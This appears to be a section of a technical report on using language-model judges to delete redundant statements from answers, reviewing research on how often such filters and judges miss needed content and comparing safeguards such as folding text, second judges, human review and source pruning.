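An error rate that is acceptable for one filter can be too high for another. *RARE* uses GPT-5 Nano to screen material for a benchmark. The model first removes facts that are incomplete, trivial or not really factual, and later removes questions with logical flaws, such as those containing their own answer. Eight researchers checked 480 of the model's decisions.

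| Stage | Removed items checked | Valid after all | Kept items checked | Flawed after all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 120 | 51 (42.5%) | 120 | 8 (6.7%) |
| Questions | 120 | 59 (49.2%) | 120 | 12 (10.0%) |

Almost half of the removals were mistakes. The researchers accept this because keeping a flawed question in a benchmark does more harm than losing a valid one. A flawed question can lower a good system's score every time someone runs the test, while a discarded question can be replaced with a new one from the source documents. But the kettle answer has only one bleach warning, so if the filter removes it, the reader doesn't get the warning at all.

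The judge in RARE assessed whether facts and questions were sound enough for a benchmark, not whether an answer needed them. Many valid facts would be unnecessary in a particular answer, so these shares don't predict how often a relevance filter would delete needed content.

RARE reports that the filter caught 89.6% of the flawed facts, but the audit sample was chosen to contain as many removed facts as kept ones. Suppose the filter removes 20% of 1,000 facts. At the error rates in the table, it would remove 115 flawed facts and keep about 53, so it would catch only 68% of the flawed facts. A developer who samples deleted and kept statements separately has to weight the results by how often the filter deletes and keeps statements.

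### Whether models notice missing text

A model can look for lost content faster and more cheaply than people can, but it can miss much of it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code changes. Three of the models were also asked to find inserted lines, and they scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

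The models were worse at finding missing lines when fewer were missing, at least in poems and number sequences. They may therefore be poor at checking a cautious filter, which removes only a sentence or two.

These models date from early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A developer doesn't need a model for this task, because ordinary software can compare two texts and list every difference. The software can't tell which differences matter, so a judge is useful for assessing each listed deletion. A weak judge can fail even at that. Alyosify and colleagues showed a small model each deletion, and it still rated most of the harmful ones as recoverable.

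Missing content is harder to detect when there is no original to compare against. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reviewing lists of acceptable answers with planted errors. The models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, the detection rate was about 30 percentage points for additions and 9 points for omissions, and the figure for omissions was compatible with no detection. The models worked without a reasoning stage. In a related task, listing all the items that meet a simple rule, reasoning almost eliminated the gap between what GPT-5.1 could judge and what it could list. That improvement may not carry over to filtering text, because no simple rule defines which statements a reader needs.

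Medical answers are closer to what a filter has to protect. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could detect when answers to patients' questions left out important information, using labels based on clinicians' assessments. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Clinicians using the models to choose which answers to read would have had to read 90–92% of them to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, about the same as if they had chosen at random.

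When a model and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases. For one answer about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician noted that it lacked advice to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged a missing warning about pre-eclampsia. Detailed rubrics and worked examples made the models flag more answers, but barely improved how well they distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones.

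### Safeguards and what they cost

Keeping a statement when in doubt is easy to build, and its only cost is clutter. How much doubt justifies keeping a statement depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let $h$ be the probability that a statement is needed, $L$ the cost of deleting a needed statement and $C$ the cost of keeping an unneeded one. Deletion is worthwhile only if

$$hL < (1-h)\,C, \quad \text{which means} \quad \frac{L}{C} < \frac{1-h}{h}.$$

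An audit gives an average value for $h$. The safer version of the redundancy filter ELIDE had a harm rate of 10.2%, so its deletions are worthwhile on average only if a harmful one does less than about nine times as much harm as leaving in a surplus sentence. If readers need two seconds to skip a surplus sentence, a harmful deletion must waste no more than about 18 seconds of their time. Deletions from film recommendations could meet that limit, but deleting a warning about chlorine gas plainly would not.

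A developer can also group the audited deletions by score and stop deleting in the score ranges where $h$ is too high. The judge's confidence is a poor substitute because Yu, Li and colleagues found it nearly as high for wrong rejections as for correct ones. Rules about what the filter may delete reduced the harm for ELIDE after stricter thresholds had failed to.

#### Marking or folding away text

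Hiding a statement behind a link instead of deleting it takes almost no computation and lets the reader undo a mistake with a click. The link also marks the gap, though the evidence that such markers help comes from tests on models. When Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" at each gap, all three models they tested identified more of the missing content.

| Model | Average F1 without markers | Average F1 with markers |
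|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The models could look up each missing line in the original, but a person sees only the marker and has to decide whether to click it. A marker that reads "One sentence hidden" gives the person with the kettle no reason to click. "Safety warning hidden" would give them one, but a program that can recognize a safety warning should leave it visible. Folding therefore works best for readers who already suspect that something is missing, and it doesn't work at all when a device reads the answer aloud.

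#### A second judge

If a second judge reviews only the proposed deletions, an answer with 50 statements and 10 proposed deletions needs only 10 more calls. The second judge should be able to restore statements but not delete more of them. Chen and colleagues warn that a review step that mainly removes items makes the omission problem worse, because the reviewer can challenge listed items but rarely notices missing ones.

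The second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of needed statements and their errors are independent, both reject only 1% of them. If the second judge repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both reject 6%.

Adding judges can also make a filter seem safer than it is. For a second test, made of model-written questions about everyday life in Taiwan, Huang and colleagues at first required three judges to approve each question unanimously. Two of the judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions they saw, while the third approved 36%, so the third made nearly all the decisions. The researchers replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on questions with planted defects.

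A developer can test a second judge the same way, by giving it proposed deletions that include warnings and conditions people have already marked as needed. If the judge approves nearly all the deletions, it uses extra compute without protecting needed content.

#### Human review

People can review every deletion when many readers will use the same text, as with a help page or a patient leaflet. In a live chat, this would take too long, so the developer has to rely on reviewing a sample of deletions.

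Reviewers should see a list of the deleted statements along with the shortened answer, so they don't have to search for what is missing. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The doctors caught factual errors at about the same rate, so people don't seem to share the models' particular trouble noticing omissions, but they still miss most omissions.

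#### Checking for required points and restoring text

A live filter has no expert answer to check against, so a model can list the points a reader needs from the original answer before filtering, and a judge can then look for each point in the filtered version. The closest evidence comes from Fox and colleagues, whose best methods listed the facts in a consultation and checked the clinical note for each one.

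Asking for a separate verdict on each fact made this method more accurate. On 131 pairs of notes, a judge that gave one overall score ranked the incomplete note below the intact one 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Giving the judge a list of facts raised this to 63%, and giving it more room to reason, without the list, raised it to 67%. Having it judge each fact as present or absent raised it to 79%.

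The method that checked facts separately and also graded their importance cost $0.45 per note. A single prompt with the same procedure cost less than $0.05 and flagged more of the incomplete notes, but it produced only a score, so a developer couldn't use it to identify which fact to put back. When Fox and colleagues ran both methods on notes from commercial products, the share of apparently acceptable notes flagged rose to 22% and 44%. Some of those notes may have been incomplete, but a developer would still have to set new thresholds using real answers.

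A check like this is most useful if the program has kept the deleted text and can restore it. Nakarmi and colleagues tried this with retrieved passages. Their system set aside passages that a model had judged irrelevant, checked the remaining evidence for gaps, and looked in the rejected passages before running a new search. It found gaps for 61 of 84 questions and filled all the gaps for 45 of those. Yet people rated the final answers no more complete than answers from a version without this step (0.749 against 0.751 on a scale from 0 to 1). Most of the questions were simple, so the gaps may not have mattered much. Storing deleted text costs very little, but restoring it automatically requires extra model calls, so this result is a reason to test first whether restoration improves the answers.

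### Shorter answers and shorter sources

In tests by Alyosify and colleagues, asking the model for a concise answer shortened the text far more than their filter did, but it selected content no better than truncation did. A stronger model than the small ones they used may select content better.

The drawback is that a concise answer comes without a list of deletions, so nobody can sample what was left out. If the bleach warning is missing, the model may have omitted it for brevity, or it might not have included it in a longer answer either. A developer can still check a concise answer and a filtered answer of about the same length against a list of required points and compare the results.

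If the model answers from retrieved documents, a program can instead remove irrelevant sentences from those documents before the model writes. Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025), in *Provence*, trained a small DeBERTa model to do this. It reads the question and a whole passage, estimates whether to keep each token, and keeps a sentence if it selected more than half of the sentence's tokens. Because it processes the whole passage, it can keep connected sentences together.

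On seven sets of questions, including biomedical ones, Provence removed roughly 50% to 80% of the retrieved text with little or no loss in answer accuracy, and accuracy improved on one set. The same two thresholds worked across all the sets. With about half of the text removed, models generated answers 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast when handling one question at a time, and about twice as fast with large batches. Pruning adds almost no extra computation if the system already uses a similar model to rank the passages.

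The finding of "little or no loss" comes from test questions with short keyword answers, so an answer could count as correct even if pruning had removed every warning and exception from the sources. Provence was also more likely to miss a relevant sentence at the very beginning or end of a passage, and it was trained only on English data. When Nakarmi and colleagues cut the retrieved text by about 96%, the average completeness rating rose from 0.60 to between 0.71 and 0.75, but the 0.60 average is based on only four answers and the difference was not statistically significant.

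To create training labels for Provence, Chirkova and colleagues compared several ways of having a larger model choose the sentences to keep. Asking it to answer the question and cite the sentences it used gave better results than asking it to list relevant information. The same approach might improve answer filters. A filter could ask a model to write a short, safe answer from the numbered statements of the long one, then keep the statements it cited. None of these studies tested this on finished answers, and the prompt would have to ask explicitly for warnings and conditions.

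Pruning the retrieved documents usually leaves a more coherent text than filtering the answer, because the model writes the answer after the deletions. Pruning has no effect on tangents that the model adds from its own knowledge, and it doesn't help when no documents are retrieved.

Filtering is the better choice when nobody can generate the answer again, for example because it comes from an archive or an outside provider. It also suits text whose exact wording matters, such as advice that a lawyer has approved, since a filter can return the remaining sentences unchanged. A filter can also record each deletion, which helps when someone has to justify what a reader did or didn't see. And if the next step works on single statements, as in Jung and colleagues' comparison of medical conclusions, the text has to be split anyway.

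These advantages seldom apply in a live chatbot. The developer controls the prompt and can usually shorten answers by changing it first, then test whether filtering out the remaining excess is worth the risk of losing needed content.
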